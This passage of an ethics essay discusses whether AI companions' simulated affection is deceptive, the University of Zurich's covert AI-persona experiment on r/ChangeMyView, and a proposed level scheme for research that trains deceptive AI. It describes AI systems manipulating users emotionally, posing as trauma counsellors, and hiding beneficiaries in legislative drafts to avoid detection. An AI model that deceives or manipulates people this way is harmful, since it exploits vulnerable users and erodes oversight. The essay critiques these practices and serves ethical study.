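Danaher also considers treating companies or their robots as fiduciaries, who must act in another person's interests, as lawyers must for their clients. He worries that the law recognises too few such relationships, and that this approach would neglect the benefits of accepting robots as friends. Still, extending fiduciary duties to apps sold as confidants seems easier than deciding whether software can be a friend.

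### Is simulated affection deceptive?

Danaher is much less worried about "I missed you". He defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that a person can judge how to treat a robot from its behaviour alone. If it consistently acts as though it loves her, she is justified in believing that it does. He claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of love, not that love is nothing but behaviour. He points out that his own partner can't look inside his mind, so she has to judge his love by what he does. He doesn't think biology should override this evidence, because some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake.

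Danaher thinks that a robot's affection is not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot, as long as its behaviour is complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but following someone around the room with its gaze and describing her clothes might. If a robot professes affection and then acts against its user's interests, the affection may be deceptive.

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, replies that behaviour can't settle the question without an explanation. He imagines someone who decides that a partner's love is fake because the partner won't marry, and leaves. The partner then behaves the same way towards somebody new, who finds the love genuine. The old and new partners disagree about what the behaviour means, so observing more of it may not help. Musiał would consider all the relevant evidence, including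 what the designers intended. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, had already argued that the strongest version of Danaher's theory relies on finding the best explanation of a robot's behaviour. According to Musiał, Danaher later accepted such reasoning and agreed that what happens inside a robot matters, but still thought that behaviour was sufficient evidence of it.

When a friend says "I missed you," she usually has. When an app sends the same message after a user has been away for three days, because a test showed that this brings people back, the test result explains the message without our having to suppose that the app missed anyone. In this argument, the company's intention is evidence that the message is false, and someone who judges deception only by its effects could use that evidence too.

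Danaher's own standards also count against many current apps. Musiał notes that the original version of ethical behaviourism treated observable brain activity as a kind of behaviour. By that standard, a server log showing no activity between chats is evidence that the app didn't miss anyone. An app that pleads with a tired user to stay seems to fail the consistency test, since a friend who cared about her would let her go to bed. Ethical behaviourism would be more persuasive for a machine whose inner workings and conduct had both suggested affection over several years.

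The public doesn't seem to find simulated feelings especially puzzling. Rosero and colleagues predicted that more people would be unsure about the robot that complained of soreness than about the other two robots, but 23% were unsure about that robot, compared with 22% for the one that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's and 20% for the one that filmed a guest. However, the story stated that the robot that complained couldn't have feelings, which assumes an answer to the question Danaher raises.

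People can also respond to a machine's affection without believing in it. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this "partial deception", as when someone hesitates to hurt a robot that she knows isn't alive. If deception requires a false belief, this isn't deception. But a user who stays up because she can't bear to upset an app loses sleep whether or not she believes it has feelings, so a company shouldn't ignore the harm merely because she knows the truth.

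### Predicting what a company will do next

If a regulator bans the phrase "I missed you", staff at the exploitative company still want lonely people to believe in the chatbot's affection, so they may try "I couldn't stop thinking about you". Suppose the exploitative company has an 80% chance of replacing one deceptive message with another, and the careless company has a 20% chance. If the regulator can watch only one company, it can expect to prevent four times as much deception by watching the exploitative one.

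A company's incentives may predict its conduct as well as its intent does. The careless company might lose subscribers after the ban and let an automatic test pick a new message, which could easily be deceptive too. The exploitative company might get new managers. A regulator should therefore give early evidence of intent less weight as it learns how each company behaves.

### Where effects should count for more

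A man who tells his sister that a bad haircut suits her takes a small risk with one person, whom he knows well. When a company tells a kind falsehood to 100 million strangers, serious harm to one in 1,000 means serious harm to 100,000 people. The company may sincerely regret this, but the harm is hardly an accident if the company could estimate it in advance. The best objection is that scale multiplies the benefits too, so a lie worth telling to one average user should be worth telling to all of them. That arithmetic is right, but a company with so many users can also afford to test how the lie affects them. A $1 million trial would cost one cent per user, so a large company has little excuse for relying on good intentions.

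Good intentions also protect vulnerable people less than they may seem to. In the study by Rosero and colleagues, a robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon. Of the 169 people who read this story, 98 justified the lie as a way to spare her feelings or prevent harm, and only 10 said that nothing could justify it. But if Maria then waits by the front door every evening and refuses her supper, her carers' kindness explains why they allowed the lie without giving them a reason to continue it. Maria may not be able to tell them what is wrong. Their intent still matters because kind carers are probably more likely to notice her at the door, but its value then lies in what it leads them to do for her.

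Outsiders often can't verify a company's intentions, especially before it releases a product. If regulators approved deceptive designs whenever a company meant well, every company would claim to mean well. Courts can infer intent from emails, bonuses and rejected designs, but usually only after something has gone wrong. The difficulty of proof is therefore a better reason to ignore intent when approving products than when punishing people.

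If we judge only by intent, we may find nothing to object to in a behaviour that nobody chose. For example, if an automated test selected a companion app's most misleading farewell, the company's staff may not have wanted any user to believe it. Whoever chose to run the test without checking its results may deserve blame. But the company should remove the message even if an investigation clears everyone.

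Decisions about withdrawing a product should also depend mainly on what will happen to its users. Suppose the exploitative company's founders add a clear reminder that the character has no feelings, purely to avoid a fine. An audit then finds that the app helps most users and harms none. Closing it to punish the founders would hurt people who did nothing wrong. To avoid rewarding the founders, a court could fine them or make them hand over what they earned from the deception. A charity whose chatbot isolates its users should change or withdraw it, even if the charity built it with good intentions.

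### Research that deceives people

Researchers often have good reasons for misleading people, so their work tests how much a good purpose can justify. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They found the AI was three to six times more successful than people at changing views.

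In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes when an ethics committee may allow a study without consent:

1. The study carries no more risk than daily life.
2. No other scientific method could answer the question.
3. The knowledge seems valuable enough to justify going without consent.
4. The researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

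Hurst adds that researchers who study a community need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school's administration. She thinks Reddit's moderators have this role.

The Zurich researchers could defend their study under the second and third conditions, but less easily under the first and fourth. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method can't show whether the AI changes the mind of someone talking to it, so the researchers could argue they had no real alternative. But they hadn't asked the moderators, who announced the experiment to the forum themselves in April 2025.

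Hurst admits that she might not have predicted the personas. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Zurich's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its decisions weren't legally binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

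Researchers who follow these rules intend to end the false belief with a debriefing, in which they explain the study's true purpose and try to undo any harm from the deception, as Athabasca University's *Principle H* describes. The American Psychological Association's rules, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, even allow psychologists to wait until the debriefing to get consent for using a recording if the study's design includes deception. A company that secretly records its users for advertisers has no plan to tell them. In research ethics, a good purpose is a reason to consider allowing a deception, but participants also need protection from its effects and a chance to learn the truth.

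### Classifying research by what it could do

Other researchers build deceptive systems to study them. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels for such work, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Biosafety levels depend on what a microbe can do, not on why anyone is studying it. Starace and colleagues likewise disregard a researcher's intent, because committees can't reliably verify it and because other people can use a published method for their own purposes.

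An evaluator imagines that someone misuses the research or releases it without safeguards, and scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

1. **Principles at stake:** how many of five ethical principles it could compromise. These are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it.
2. **Severity:** how bad the harm could be, however unlikely.
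3. **Reversibility:** how hard it would be to undo the harm.
4. **Scale:** how many people it could affect.
5. **Vulnerability:** whether it would fall mainly on people who are less able to protect themselves, such as children or people in crisis.

The highest score sets the level, so that one serious danger isn't overlooked because the average is low. For example, a study that trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. It belongs at level 3, even though its average is 2. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

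| Level | Typical research | Main safeguards added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deception that people learn about at once, with negligible harm | Ethics approval, consent where it applies, documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a limited setting, with recoverable harm | Restricted access to code, discussion of possible misuse |
| 3 | Deception that could do lasting harm or affect a whole platform | Methods to detect and counter it, monitoring, outside review |
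| 4 | Deception that evades detection or could do irreversible harm | Vetted staff, notice to regulators, security audits, limits on publication |

A program that bluffs in a game where players guess who is secretly on the other team scores 1 on every criterion. The players have agreed to take part, the program can't function outside the game, and each round starts afresh. By contrast, another system drafts amendments to real bills in the US Congress, hides which companies would benefit and rewords the text to avoid detection. It scores 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3, and belongs at level 4 even though the researchers built it to learn how language models can mislead people without lying.

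The proposal still depends partly on intention. It applies only to systems that deceive under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to intentionally influence someone's decision. Hallucinations and bugs fall outside the proposal, however much harm they do. Starace and colleagues judge the system's intention from how it works and ignore the researcher's motives. For example, they place Meta's *Diplomacy* program CICERO at level 2, although Meta wanted it to be largely honest.

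It makes sense to ignore motives when choosing safeguards, but less so when deciding whether to allow the research. Smallpox needs the same containment whether researchers want to develop a vaccine or are just curious, but a government would be foolish to approve both projects. Ethics committees, which must approve research even at level 1, can still consider whether a project is worth doing.

The levels also can't replace consent. The Zurich researchers' method worked on a real forum, so it might well score 3 for scale. At level 3, the researchers would have had to develop ways to detect such accounts, which Reddit would probably have welcomed. But the scores mostly cover what could happen if someone later misused a method, and the people on r/ChangeMyView were complaining about what the researchers had already done to them.

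There is little evidence so far that the levels work in practice. The designers scored all eight of their example studies themselves, and they acknowledge that others might judge severity and vulnerability differently. The levels also ignore how likely the worst outcome is, so they may burden some fairly safe research with expensive precautions. The designers accept this risk because they think underestimating a concentrated danger would be worse.

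### Combining intent and effects

Outside research, a regulator could act only when a product does enough harm, and then impose a larger penalty if the company intended the deception. Suppose it fines companies whose deceptive products seriously harm at least one in 1,000 users, and doubles the fine for intentional deception. The exploitative company and the careless one would both be well over the threshold, since 3% of their users stopped seeing their friends, but only the exploitative company would pay double.

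This rule lets a regulator act quickly without proving intent, but it misses deliberate deceptions that do little harm to each person. A company that cheats a million people out of $2 each takes $2 million without seriously harming anyone. The regulator could use a lower harm threshold for deliberate deception, but it would have to prove intent in those cases.

Another option is to use separate tests for the product and its maker. Whether the product can stay on the market would depend on its likely effects, and how much blame the maker deserves would depend on the maker's intent, knowledge and care.

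| Case | Harm threshold, with intent as an aggravating factor | Separate tests for product and maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lie that fools nobody | No action | The product can stay, but its makers deserve blame |
| Serious harm that a careful developer couldn't foresee | A fine, unless there is an exception for careful developers | The developer must fix the product but deserves no blame |
| A kind lie that isolates many users | A double fine, because the company intended the deception | The company must change or withdraw the product; blame depends on its motive and care |
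| A confidant that secretly records for advertisers, with no measurable harm | No action | Its makers deserve blame, but the product might pass |
| A useful, honest app whose founders used to deceive people | No action while it remains honest | The app can stay, but its founders deserve blame for the past |

Separate tests for the developer and the product seem to handle most of these cases better, because a regulator can fix a product without punishing a blameless developer, or punish founders without closing a useful app. The secret recording is the exception. If the product test counts only measurable harm, a company could keep selling a product that secretly records what users confide in it, as long as the recordings never hurt them. The test would also have to cover what users believe about whose interests the product serves. To apply it, a regulator would need to find out why the company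 wants the recordings, and so would have to consider the company's intentions when judging the product.
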